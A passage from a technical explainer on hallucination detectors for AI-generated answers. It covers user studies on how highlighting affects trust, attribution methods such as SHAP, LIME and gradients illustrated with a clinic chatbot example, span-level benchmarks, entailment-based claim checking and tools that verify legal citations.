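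An exploratory analysis may explain the increase. Do and colleagues divided participants by how accurate they had rated the plain answer. Those who had given it a low rating trusted the system more after seeing the colours, presumably because the colours marked errors they had already noticed. Those who had thought it accurate trusted the system less. Only 30 of the 208 participants were in the second group, and some of the pattern could have arisen by chance, because people who give an unusually high or low first rating tend to give a more average one next time.

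The order of the task could also have inflated the overall increase, because everyone saw the plain version first and may have guessed that the later ones were meant as improvements. It is also not obvious that more trust was warranted. Participants were asked about the system that generated the response, and that response was half wrong in every version. The increase makes sense only if they counted the scores, which were reliable by design, as part of the system.

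*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) found that highlighting parts of an AI answer according to the model's confidence lowered trust. A sample of 4,927 people representative of American adults read answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions on public issues, such as gun control, inflation and how often adults need vaccines. One group saw highlighted answers, with either only low-confidence text marked in orange or high-confidence text marked in green as well. Both designs reduced trust and willingness to share the answer with a friend, compared with the same answers without highlights, and orange alone reduced both more. According to the abstract, trust falls whether the confidence shown is high or low, but no version used green alone, so the effect of high-confidence marks by themselves remains unknown.

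Participants who saw the highlights also clicked less and spent less time on the results than those who saw plain AI answers. The trust questions were about each answer as a whole, so the experiment can't show whether people doubted the right sentences.

Another group read Google's explanation of how AI search works, including its advantages and limitations. On average, the explanation made no difference to trust, though it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI. A general explanation of a system is much less informative than a reason for a particular verdict. In the clinic example, it would be like telling the patient that the detector compares answers with documents, without mentioning Dr Lee's age.

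The two highlighting results may be compatible. The IBM participants had a source text beside the answer, and most had already noticed that something was wrong, so the colours confirmed their judgement. The search participants had no such text, and for many of them an orange mark may have been the first sign of a problem. If so, a flag lowers trust when it reveals a problem and raises it when it confirms what the reader has already found. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation, but the IBM team's results, split by initial accuracy rating, are consistent with it.

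### Removing the doubtful words

Do and Geyer tested an alternative that gives readers less information. They recruited 148 employees of their company to act as journalists. Each participant read four biographies written by ChatGPT, in one of five versions. An existing dataset supplied human judgements of every claim in the biographies, and 43 per cent of the claims were false. After each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and they could check the person's Wikipedia page. At the end they rated how trustworthy the AI was.

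| Version of the answer | Trust (1 to 5) | Correct judgements | Opened Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.22 | 78% | 58% |
| False parts highlighted | 3.23 | 66% | 37% |
| True parts highlighted | 3.31 | 78% | 60% |
| False parts removed | 3.87 | 86% | 59% |
| False parts made vague | 3.87 | 90% | 56% |

The "removed" version replaced the false text with two dots in square brackets. The "vague" version changed a claim that a man moved "to Paris in 1950" to say that he moved to another country in the 1950s. Participants trusted these two versions significantly more than the other three. Both also led to more correct judgements than highlighting the false parts, but their advantage over the plain answer was not significant. Participants' use of Wikipedia did not differ significantly between versions.

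This counts against a simple link between transparency and trust. Readers who could see exactly which claims were doubtful trusted the AI no more than readers who saw no marks. Those who could not see the doubtful claims trusted it most. Highlighting also did not significantly improve people's sense of when the AI might be wrong. The marks were perfectly accurate, so rejecting every highlighted claim and accepting the rest would have meant judging every statement correctly, but readers who saw the highlighting were right only 66 per cent of the time.

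The extra trust was largely warranted within the experiment, because the removed text was false and the remaining text was more accurate. Participants noticed this and rated the edited answers as more correct. Trust in the model that wrote the biographies is harder to justify, since it had made just as many errors whichever version participants saw.

The case for removal is weaker with a real detector. The biographies contained 34 claims on average, about 15 of them false. Suppose a detector caught 70 per cent of the false claims and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the true ones, roughly the rates that Obeso and colleagues reported for names and dates. It would delete about ten false claims and two true ones. Four or five of the remaining 22 or so claims would still be false, about a fifth of the edited biography, and none of them would be marked. If readers trusted this version as much as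 they trusted the perfectly edited one, they would trust it too much. They also could not contest a deletion, because they would not know what the text had contained. Do and Geyer recognize that their approach could hide correct information, and they say their conclusions do not cover high-stakes decisions that need human checks.

The clinic could adopt Do and Geyer's proposed compromise, in which the page hides doubtful text but reveals it when the user moves the mouse over the gap. The patient would first read "Dr Lee joined the clinic in 2015" and could then reveal the missing age if it mattered.

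### What people do with the advice

Trust ratings don't show whether people accept the right answers. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) measured reliance directly with 400 participants. Each person answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, some of it good and some bad, and answered again. A control group saw the advice unchanged. Each of the other groups saw it with a disclaimer urging them to verify it, with highlights on uncertain words, or as hints in place of a direct answer.

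The three changes reduced overreliance, but they also tended to reduce reliance on good advice. Warren and colleagues cite this trade-off as a result about highlighting, but Bo and colleagues report it for the three changes as a group. Highlighting, which marks specific words, affected reliance the least of the three and worsened people's opinion of the advice. Only the disclaimer, a fixed warning with no information about the particular answer, improved people's ability to accept good advice and reject bad advice, and only on the logic questions.

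The highlights may have done badly because they need explaining themselves. Bo and colleagues note that users would have to know that highlights reflect uncertainty about individual tokens, not about meaning. For example, a model might give similar probabilities to "joined the clinic" and "started at the clinic", so "joined" would be highlighted even though the fact is correct. A patient who took the highlight as a warning about Dr Lee's employment would reject a true statement.

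This makes a fall in trust hard to interpret. If a flag makes people doubt everything in an answer, they will avoid some errors but lose some correct information, and the flag's value depends on which would do more harm. Someone who rejects a correct drug dose may only have to phone a pharmacist. People may also not realize they have chosen badly. In some conditions, participants' confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than after they chose correctly.

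### An analogy from lie detection

The experiment by Loconte and colleagues measured how people respond to a detector's verdicts, but it concerns people suspected of lying, not chatbots, so it can serve only as an analogy. The 373 participants read short truthful and deceptive accounts of events such as operations, car accidents and missed deadlines. Each account came with the verdict of a supposed AI lie detector, shown on a slider from −50 (certainly a lie) to 50 (certainly true), and participants gave their own verdict on an identical slider. The detector was right 54 per cent of the time for one group and 89 per cent for the other, and both groups had information about its accuracy.

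People's verdicts were on average 19.4 points closer to "true" than the detector's when it indicated a lie, but only 5.3 points closer to "lie" when it indicated the truth. They differed most from the detector when it was confident that a statement was a lie. People lost accuracy by departing from the accurate detector, whose verdicts alone separated lies from truths with an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.76 for the people it advised. With the weak detector, people scored 0.57 and the detector 0.54, which was not a significant difference.

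The effect of confidence is partly arithmetic, because a verdict of −45 leaves far more room to move towards "true" than a verdict of −5. Someone who ignored the detector and always placed the slider slightly on the "true" side would produce much the same pattern. But people did not ignore it completely, since they judged much better with the accurate detector than with the weak one.

They also departed less from the accurate detector's accusations (17.0 points) than from the weak detector's (21.8 points). Information about the accurate detector's track record seems to have made them somewhat more willing to accept its accusations, although neither detector gave reasons for any verdict. A developer could similarly report how many of a hallucination detector's flags on the clinic's own answers were correct, without explaining any single flag.

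The comparison with lie detection has limits. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people hesitate to accuse others partly because a false accusation has social consequences, but a patient who doubts a chatbot insults nobody. Their other suggestion, that people generally assume others are honest until they have strong cause for suspicion, may apply better. A patient may make the same assumption about a fluent sentence about Dr Lee, and a score of 0.87 without a reason might not be enough to change that. Adding a reason might be enough, but we can't tell from this experiment because none of its participants received one.

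## Can a detector show which words drove its verdict?

A developer can show the score of 0.87 together with an attribution for each word, a number that measures how much the word raised the score towards "hallucinated" (positive) or lowered it (negative). Most attribution methods work on an existing detector without retraining.

The methods measure a word's effect in different ways and can disagree even in a very small case. Suppose the clinic's developers treat two phrases as units, A = "at the age of 34" and B = "in 2015", and run the detector on the chatbot's sentence with and without each phrase:

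| Version of the sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| Dr Lee joined the clinic | 0.10 |
| Dr Lee joined the clinic in 2015 | 0.14 |
| Dr Lee joined the clinic at the age of 34 | 0.80 |
| Dr Lee joined the clinic in 2015 at the age of 34 | 0.87 |

The sentence scores 0.10 with neither phrase, so the two phrases must account for the other 0.77.

### Deleting a phrase

The most direct method deletes a phrase and scores the sentence again. If f(x) is the score of the full sentence and f(x without i) is the score after deleting phrase i, the attribution is

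aᵢ = f(x) − f(x without i).

Deleting A lowers the score from 0.87 to 0.14, so A gets 0.73. Deleting B lowers it to 0.80, so B gets 0.07. The verdict therefore depends mostly on the age. But the two attributions add up to 0.80, more than the 0.77 the phrases contributed. Together, the phrases raise the score by 0.03 more than the sum of their separate effects (0.70 and 0.04), and deletion counts this extra 0.03 twice, once for each phrase.

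Deletion works on any detector that developers can rerun, and it needs one extra run per word or phrase. With a probe, the generator also has to process each edited answer again to produce new hidden states.

### Sharing the credit

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the 0.77 without counting anything twice. SHAP, the explanation method based on them, adds the phrases one at a time and records how much the score rises at each step. A phrase's credit is its average rise over every possible order:

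φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ].

Here n is the number of phrases, and the sum covers every set S of phrases that excludes i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the phrases in S come before i.

Two phrases can be added in only two orders. A raises the score by 0.70 if it comes first and by 0.73 if second, which averages 0.715. B raises it by 0.04 if first and by 0.07 if second, which averages 0.055. The two averages add up to 0.77, the total increase from adding both phrases.

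Calculating Shapley values exactly takes a lot of computation, because the number of runs grows as 2ᴺ for N words, according to *Usable XAI* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a review of explanation methods for language models. The chatbot's twelve-word sentence would already need 4,096 versions, so in practice programs estimate the values from a sample. *LLMs for Explainable AI* (2025) adds that SHAP can describe a whole model as well as a single prediction. For instance, a developer could average the values for numbers across thousands of verdicts to see whether numbers generally make the detector more likely to flag a hallucination.

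### Fitting a simpler model

LIME imitates the detector with a formula that people can read, but only for texts close to the one in question. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it for classifiers of any kind. For text, the program deletes random words to make many versions of the original, runs the classifier on each and fits a weighted sum to the scores:

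g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ,

where zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is missing. The weights w are the explanation. The program chooses them to minimize

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]², with π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²).

D is the distance between a version and the original text, so versions close to the original count most, and σ controls how quickly influence falls with distance. LIME also limits how many words can have a weight, to keep the explanation short.

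If all four versions of the sentence about Dr Lee count equally, the best fit gives A a weight of 0.715 and B a weight of 0.055, the same as the Shapley values. If a version with one phrase missing instead counts half as much as the full sentence, and the version with neither counts a tenth as much, the weights become 0.724 and 0.064. Neither fit reproduces all four scores exactly, because a simple sum cannot include the extra 0.03 that the phrases produce together. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) warns for this reason that a linear substitute may not truthfully explain the original model.

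The random deletions are another source of variation. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to them because versions far from the original text count for little. However, the later paper *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies the sampling as a source of uncertainty in the explanation, and *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) mentions documented instability across repeated runs. A patient who reloaded the page might therefore see different words highlighted for the same verdict.

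LIME can still be useful to developers, particularly if a detector has learned to rely on certain words as a shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. One of the influential words was "Posting", which is unrelated to either subject. It appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. The accuracy figure did not reveal that the classifier relied on such words.

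### Using the gradient

If developers have access to the detector's internals, they can avoid deleting anything. The gradient measures how fast the score would change if the numbers representing a word changed slightly. Multiplying it by those numbers gives

aᵢ = (∂f/∂xᵢ) · xᵢ,

where xᵢ is the list of numbers for word i. This takes one run of the detector and one pass backwards through it, however long the answer is. The four scores in the table are not enough to calculate it, because two detectors could give the same four scores and have different gradients.

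For a linear probe, the method adds little to what the weights already show. The attribution of position j in the hidden state is p(1 − p)wⱼhⱼ, which is the probe's own term wⱼhⱼ times a factor common to all positions. That factor is 0.113 at a score of 0.87 but only 0.0099 at 0.99. Stronger evidence that raised the score from 0.87 to 0.99 could therefore make the attributions smaller, because the score has little room left to rise.

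In deeper networks the gradient can also change from one input to another, so the gradient at the full sentence may not accurately predict what would happen without the word. A variant called integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. Wu and colleagues note that it needs many passes instead of one.

### Attributions in working detectors

*FaithSCAN* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for answers about images. The detector is a small network that reads image features and three signals for each token of the answer: its log-probability, the entropy of the generator's prediction (how widely the probability spreads over possible tokens) and the hidden state, which the paper calls an embedding. For each verdict, gradient times input gives a separate attribution for each of the three signals at each token. This is more informative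 than a plain highlight, because it distinguishes a word to which the generator gave a low probability from one whose hidden state the detector associated with hallucination.

In the published example, a generator called a chair a stool because it missed the backrest, and the attributions were strongly positive on the wrong words. Tong and colleagues say this agrees with human intuition, but one example can't show how often the attributions do so. The explanation leaves out the image because the team could not easily map the combined visual features back to parts of the picture. A user would learn that "stool" drove the verdict but not that the backrest mattered. In the team's tests, the hidden state was the most useful of the three signals and log-probability the least, so much of the attribution may go to the signal that people find hardest to interpret.

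Attributions are as easy to calculate for a wrong verdict as for a right one. When the team trained FaithSCAN on one image dataset and tested it on another, its AUROC on answers from that same generator ranged from 0.41 to 0.72. A developer would get equally detailed attributions from the versions that did worse than chance.

RePPL builds its score from numbers for individual tokens, so it doesn't need a separate explanation method. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RePPL*, sample ten answers to each question. They use the generator's attention, the weights with which it draws on earlier tokens, to estimate how much each token of the question contributes to each answer. If rᵢ is the standard deviation of token i's contribution divided by its mean, the uncertainty from a question of T tokens is

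(1/T) Σ log(1 + rᵢ).

RePPL multiplies this by a version of log-perplexity for the answer. A reader can therefore see which tokens in the question and the answer contributed to the score. The method's AUROC averaged 0.833 across three open models on four combined question-answering datasets.

These numbers measure uncertainty rather than error. A highlight on "Lee" in the patient's question would mean that the generator's use of the name varied between samples, not that the name was wrong. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the highlights do not fully agree with human judgement and that the method mainly captures hallucinations that come with uncertainty.

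An older experiment used attributions as the input to a detector. Wu and colleagues suspected that a model asked for a story about an invented "King Renoit" may hallucinate because the command "tell me a story" outweighs the name. They used a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate how strongly each word of a prompt influenced ChatGPT's answer. They then averaged the estimates by part of speech and trained a classifier on the resulting 82 numbers. It achieved an F1 score of about 0.81, close to the 0.83 of a fact-checking tool that used GPT-4. F1 combines precision (P), the share of flags that are right, with recall (R), the share of hallucinations that the detector catches:

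F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The result is weaker than it looks. Random guessing had a precision of 88 per cent, which implies that about 88 per cent of the test answers were hallucinated, so a rule that flagged every answer would have had an F1 score of about 0.94.

*TPA* (2025) uses a similar idea with 126 features and reports an F1 of 0.87 and an AUROC of 0.91 on RAGTruth answers from Mistral-7B. In both cases the attributions concern the generator's words, and a second model turns them into a verdict, which needs its own explanation.

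### Locating the error

An attribution shows which words affected the score, but a user usually wants to know which words are wrong. In the worked example, "in 2015" has a positive attribution under deletion, Shapley values and LIME, although the passage supports the date. These attributions may describe the detector accurately, but a patient who saw the date highlighted would probably take it for an error.

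Span-level detectors are trained to mark the words that are wrong. LettuceDetect, for example, is a token classifier built on ModernBERT. It doesn't explain its marks, so a developer who wanted to know why it marked certain words would have to run an attribution method, as with any other verdict.

Finding the right words is much harder than finding the right answers. Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SOPO*, compared detectors on RAGTruth by the number of characters that their marks shared with the human ones. Precision is the share of the detector's marked characters that humans also marked, and recall is the share of the human-marked characters that the detector found:

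| Detector | Precision | Recall | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOPO-4B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| LettuceDetect-Large | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| o3 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

SOPO-4B is a 4-billion-parameter model that the team trained by reinforcement learning, with hints from a larger model. The last three are general models from 2024 and 2025 that were given only a prompt. SOPO-4B had an F1 of 0.85 when it only had to decide whether an answer contained any hallucination.

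Some of the gap comes from disagreement about where an error begins and ends. If annotators mark all 16 characters of "at the age of 34" and the detector marks only "34", precision is 1 but recall is 2/16, for an F1 of 0.22. The patient would find either mark useful. Such differences matter because most errors in RAGTruth are short phrases. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that the marked spans had a median length of five tokens and that only 10.5 per cent were single tokens.

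The human marks are also incomplete. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a second annotation of 408 RAGTruth answers increased the number of marked spans from 86 to 865. Against the fuller marks, LettuceDetect's marks were nearly always right (precision 0.91), but it missed most of the hallucinated text (recall 0.14). GPT-5's low precision in the table may be partly due to real errors that the original annotators missed. Researchers can't easily check this on other data, since Furumai and colleagues know of no other public RAG benchmark with human marks detailed enough for scoring tokens.

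Methods that skip this training are not a good substitute for it. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) looked for the stretch of each RAGTruth answer that the generator had given the lowest probability. In the version that did best on this test, that stretch overlapped a human-marked error only about 15 per cent of the time.

Contradictions may be especially hard to locate. Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, trained a detector to predict each word of an answer from the source and to flag the words it could not predict. In a sample that one of them checked by hand, the detector misjudged 32 of the 41 words that contradicted the source, but only 12 of the 71 that merely lacked support. That is a small sample from one detector, but if the pattern is common, an unmarked "2016" would be poor evidence that Dr Lee joined in 2016.

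### Where word scores mislead

When two words carry the same information, deleting one at a time can understate their influence. Suppose the detector reacts to either "age" or "34". The sentence about Dr Lee scores 0.87 with both words, 0.85 with only one and 0.14 with neither. Deleting either word lowers the score by just 0.02, so both look unimportant, but deleting both lowers it by 0.73. Shapley values give each word half of that drop, 0.365. LIME, if limited to a few words, might keep one and drop the other. Wu and colleagues note that deletion assumes independent features, which words in a sentence are not. Treating "at the age of 34" as one unit avoids the problem here, but someone has to choose the units before knowing what the detector responds to.

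Deletion also produces sentences unlike anything in the detector's training data. "Dr Lee joined the clinic in 2015 at the age of" might get a high score because it is incomplete, so "34" would appear to matter less than it does. *LIME-LLM* (2026) argues that such text makes attributions unstable and misleading. It has a language model write fluent alternatives instead and reports AUROC gains of 34 to 135 per cent over standard LIME.

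Replacing words with fluent alternatives also causes a problem for hallucination detectors, because the result depends on the replacement. If "at the age of 34" becomes "at the age of 41", the new age has no more support than the old one, so a good detector should return about the same score, and the number 34 would seem to have no influence. Changing the phrase to "after training in Leeds", which the passage supports, should lower the score sharply. Both comparisons are legitimate, but the first tests whether this particular number matters, while the second tests whether an unsupported claim matters. The patient can't tell from a highlight alone which comparison produced it.

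Sometimes no particular word causes the verdict. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a similar case in images, a model that classifies sepia photographs as "retro", where no single patch of the picture explains the result. A detector that responds to the length of an answer presents the same problem. Removing one word from a hundred hardly changes the length, so every word would get a similarly small attribution.

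Omissions are even harder to mark. If a leaflet describes a drug as safe for people without kidney disease and the chatbot calls it only "safe", the error is the missing condition. A detector could mark "safe", but the user would still have to work out what was missing.

Highlighting the source poses a similar problem for Dr Lee's age, because the passage contains no age to highlight. Yamada and Arase encountered this problem when they had their detector match each word of an answer to a word in the source. When an unsupported word had no relevant counterpart, they counted a match with a punctuation mark or a word such as "the" as correct.

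## Can a detector show the evidence behind its verdict?

Because the clinic's passage gives no age, a detector cannot highlight one there, but it can show the patient a short statement saying that the age is missing. To produce such statements, some developers replace the single score with a series of smaller checks. The program splits the answer into claims and finds the part of the source closest to each one. It then decides whether that text supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither, and combines the results into a verdict.

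### From one score to a list of claims

*HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, includes a simple version of this approach. A language model splits the answer into claims that make sense on their own. A similarity search picks the most relevant passage eⱼ for each claim cⱼ, and an entailment model estimates the probability that the passage supports the claim. The score for an answer with N claims is

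s = 1 − (1/N) Σ P(eⱼ supports cⱼ).

The chatbot's sentence contains two claims. A detector that compares them with the clinic's passage might assign the following probabilities. The third row adds a wrong year for comparison.

| Claim | Supported | Left open | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Lee joined the clinic in 2015 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Dr Lee was 34 on joining the clinic | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
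| Dr Lee joined the clinic in 2016 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 |

The first two rows show the patient that the passage confirms the date and doesn't mention the age. The combined score is less helpful. The two claims' support averages 0.505, so s is 0.495, and at a threshold of 0.5 the answer would pass even though half of it has no support. If the developer used the least supported claim instead of the average, the score would be 0.97 and the answer would be flagged, so developers who agree on every row could still reach different verdicts.

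### Unsupported or contradicted

The formula uses only the "supported" column, so it treats the age (0.03) and the wrong year (0.01) almost identically, although they are different problems for the patient. The passage contradicts "2016", and the patient can see this by reading two short sentences. But the passage neither supports nor contradicts "34", so the patient would have to ask the clinic or look elsewhere to check it.

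The evidence would therefore support labelling the age "not in the retrieved passage", but not "false". Even "not in the clinic's documents" could be wrong, because the search may have missed a page that gives Dr Lee's date of birth.

### A map of source against answer

*Explainable Hallucination through Natural Language Inference Mapping* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents HaluMap, a method that can display these judgements as a heatmap. It divides the source and the answer into segments, such as sentences. An entailment model compares every source segment with every answer segment and gives each pair three probabilities, as in the table above. These are arranged in a grid with a row for each source segment and a column for each answer segment. A strong colour in the grid of contradiction probabilities marks both the doubtful segment of the answer and the source segment that conflicts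 with it.

The raw grid is noisy because the entailment model also labels some sentence pairs as contradictory when they don't conflict. In one of the team's examples, a news article about the Germanwings plane crash, the model labeled a psychologist's remark about rage as contradicting many of the article's other sentences. The remark would have given an accurate summary a high contradiction score.

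Chen and colleagues correct for this by comparing the source with itself. They assume that a document rarely contradicts itself, so they treat a source sentence's average contradiction with its own document as background noise and subtract it from that sentence's row. They do the same for entailment:

corrected(m, n) = raw(m, n) − background(m),

where m is the source sentence and n the answer sentence. If the psychologist's remark had a background of 0.60, a contradiction of 0.65 with the summary would shrink to 0.05. Unfortunately a real contradiction of 0.95 would also shrink, to 0.35. The correction needs a source with several sentences, so it could do little for the clinic's one-sentence passage.

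The team compared HaluMap with SummaC, an earlier method that also scores pairs of sentences, and with other detectors. The figures are balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's success rates on hallucinated and sound answers, so guessing gives 50 per cent. (For HaluEval, which has equal numbers of both, this is the same as ordinary accuracy.)

| Benchmark | SummaC method | HaluMap, uncorrected | HaluMap, corrected | Another detector |
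|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC (summaries) | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.8 | ChatGPT, reasoning step by step: 74.0 |
| HaluEval (three tasks) | 61.2 | 68.9 | 69.4 | ChatGPT: 64.5 |
| LLM-AggreFact (ten datasets) | 67.9 | 67.8 | 69.6 | MiniCheck: 74.7 |

HaluMap needs no training on hallucination labels, and it outperformed the other methods that need none. MiniCheck, which does need training, beat it by five points. The correction added at most 1.8 points to the average, so its main benefit may be a more readable map. All these scores are for whole answers. Chen and colleagues offer only individual examples, not a measurement, as evidence that the map picks out the right sentence.

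They also tested ways of combining the grid into one score. On the SummaC benchmark, averaging the support for each sentence of the answer scored 75.8 per cent, while judging the answer by its least supported sentence scored only 62.9. On RAGTruth, however, Bouke found that judging the answer by its most suspicious sentence worked better. The results differ possibly because a single mistake by the entailment model can spoil a verdict based on the worst sentence, so that rule may work only with a more accurate model.

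### Comparing graphs of facts

*KEA Explain* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) breaks text into triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dr Lee, joined the clinic in, 2015). A language model extracts triples from the answer and from the reference text. If there is no reference text, the program looks up the people and things in the answer in Wikidata, a public database of 114.7 million items. The linked triples form a knowledge graph, and the program keeps only the reference triples most similar to those in the answer.

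The program flags an answer if the similarity between the two graphs is below a threshold. To measure similarity, it first groups labels with similar meanings and counts how many the graphs share. It then replaces every label with a code that stands for the label and its neighbours, counts again, and repeats this several times. In an example from the paper, Paris is the capital of France in both graphs, but the currency is the euro in one and the franc in the other. Each graph has five labels, counting relations as well as things. They share four labels at the start, three after one round and two after the next, because the difference spreads to neighbouring labels. That makes 9 matches out of a possible 15, a similarity of 0.6.

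A separate step produces the explanation. The program searches the full graphs for conflicting triples, pairs in which two parts match and the third differs. If the answer contains (France, capital, Rome) and the reference (France, capital city, Paris), the program lists two edits, deleting the first triple and adding the second. GPT-4o-mini then uses the edits and both texts to write a paragraph of explanation. In one published example, a summary said that the cricketer Ben Stokes had broken his neck. The explanation gave the correct detail from the original article, that he had broken his wrist by punching a locker. Haskins and Adams aim for this kind of contrast because there is evidence that people prefer explanations of why one thing is the case rather than another. The Stokes explanation also included a complaint that the summary missed "a more nuanced connection" between England and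 a cricket ground, which is too vague for a reader to check.

This works better for contradictions than for unsupported additions. If the chatbot had written 2016, the program could pair that triple with the one for 2015 and list the correction. Dr Lee's age has no counterpart in the passage, so the program would have no conflicting pair to list, and GPT-4o-mini would have to detect the unsupported detail from the texts alone. The age might also be missing from the graph, because the extraction prompt includes an instruction to skip less important details.

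The explanation may also miss the real reason for the verdict. The detector flags an answer for low overall similarity, which could result from many harmless differences in wording, but the explanation would still focus on whatever conflicts the separate search found. HaluMap has less of this problem because its score comes directly from the grid. But the published scores come from the entailment values, so a user who saw only the contradiction map would not see the values behind the score.

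On two sets of news summaries, KEA Explain had a balanced accuracy of 0.76 and 0.71. On biographies written by GPT-3, which it checked without a reference text, its balanced accuracy was only 0.52, barely better than guessing. It caught 98 per cent of the inaccurate sentences in the biographies and had an F1 score of 0.841, but 73 per cent of all the sentences were inaccurate, so flagging every sentence would have scored 0.844. Haskins and Adams blame the false alarms on people and things that the program can't find in Wikidata or matches to the wrong entry. It would probably have this problem with a doctor at a local clinic.

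The threshold is another difficulty. The best value was 0.15 on one set of summaries, 0.50 on the other and 0.30 on the biographies. The two graphs about France, with a similarity of 0.6, would pass at all three. KEA Explain uses five rounds of relabelling instead of two, which would lower the similarity to between 0.33 and 0.50, depending on whether labels spread along links in both directions. The wrong currency would still pass at the two lower thresholds.

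### Checking legal citations

Legal citations suit this approach because each one refers to a particular document. An American citation such as "995 F.2d 348" gives the volume, the series of law reports and the page where the decision begins. Chatbots often invent such citations. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a public database of more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide involving material fabricated by AI.

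In October 2026, Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) announced Mellea-LRC, a checker built by two master's students. It extracts the case citations from a legal document, then checks whether each case is real and supports what the document says. Language models carry out these steps, and a framework from IBM repeats each request until the output satisfies rules the developers wrote as ordinary code. The team tested the tool on 26 court filings that contained false citations. The tool takes about eight minutes per document. The announcement gives no accuracy figures.

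A lawyer who gets the verdict "no such case" doesn't need to trust the language model, because anyone can look up the volume and page. The Free Law Project, a non-profit, runs a public lookup service that draws on nearly ten million citations, according to *Combat Hallucinations and Look Up Citations with our New API* (Lissner, 2024). If the case exists, the lawyer can also open it and read it.

Other errors are harder to check. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted five kinds of error in excerpts from real appeal briefs and added some false summaries of cases that language models had written. They then had several models look for the errors, with up to 30 steps per excerpt to search legal databases and the web. GPT-5 did best:

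| Error | What a checker needs | Errors GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A citation lookup | 100% |
| The citation belongs to a different case | A citation lookup | 97.1% |
| The quotation is inexact | The text of the decision | 82.6% |
| The decision does not support the point | The text of the decision | 84.0% |
| The page number is wrong | The text with official page numbers | 18.2% |

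*Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's blog post on the study, attributes the last figure to a lack of access, since free databases often leave out the official page numbers. A user without a paid subscription would have the same problem. GPT-5 also raised many false alarms, and only 48 per cent of the passages it flagged contained a planted error.

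Some of the false alarms came from failed searches. The test included 129 correct citations that returned no result in CourtListener, the Free Law Project's database. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, flagged 66 per cent of them as hallucinated, and GPT-5 flagged 24 per cent. GPT-5 confirmed 24 of the citations through other sources and left 60 undecided. "Not found" is the right verdict for a citation that no available source confirms or refutes, just as "not in the retrieved passage" is the right verdict for Dr Lee's age.

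Finding a case doesn't always prove that it is real, either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial databases, both initially carried the full text of a fake case from a 2023 lawsuit and linked its citations to other fake cases. The text disappeared from both within days, but until then a lookup could have returned a convincing result.

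### Is this transparent?

*Graphing the Truth* (2025) says that graph-based methods have gained ground because people can reproduce and interpret their results. But these methods still use neural networks for most steps. Language models split the answer or extract the triples, another network finds similar text, and in many systems an entailment model makes the final judgement. Each of these models can make a mistake without showing what caused it.

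The choice of entailment model can change the results. GraphEval, an earlier method, extracts triples from an answer and checks each one against the source with an entailment model. In figures that Haskins and Adams cite, its average balanced accuracy on the two sets of news summaries was 0.71, 0.72 or 0.79, depending on the entailment model. The same triples and source could therefore get different verdicts from different models. *Graphing the Truth* lists this variation among GraphEval's weaknesses, along with the difficulty of tracing its results.

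An answer can also be split into facts in more than one way. In *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025) wrote detailed guidelines for dividing German administrative documents into single facts. People and language models still disagreed about how finely to divide sentences and whether to repeat the conditions attached to a fact. Some models merged separate facts or dropped conditions. A poster on the project uses the sentence "The dog was brown and very tall" to raise the question of how many facts a sentence contains.

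Such choices can change the verdict. Suppose the program splits the chatbot's first claim into "Dr Lee joined the clinic" and "Dr Lee joined in 2015", each with a support of 0.98. The *HalluScan* score falls from 0.495 to 0.34, although the answer is the same. A chatbot could lower the score further by adding more true details, without correcting the age. Dropping a condition is worse, because the program then checks a claim that the chatbot never made. For example, a chatbot may correctly repeat that a drug is safe for people without kidney disease, but the program may extract only "the drug is safe".

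Retrieval can fail even if the evidence exists and the search works as designed. One page on the clinic's website might say that Dr Lee was born in January 1981, and another that Dr Lee joined in December 2015. Together they show that Dr Lee joined at 34, but neither page shows this alone. A method that compares each claim with a single passage would classify the age as unsupported.

Defenders of the approach can reply that a person can check each step without understanding the networks. The patient can check whether the age is on the list of claims and whether the retrieved passage gives an age. The patient can also notice if the passage is about another doctor. In the Princeton study, for example, one of the original briefs, written before lawyers had chatbots, cited Vela v. City of Houston as "216 F.3d 659". GPT-5 found that the volume should have been 276, and anyone with access to the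 reports can confirm this by looking up both numbers.

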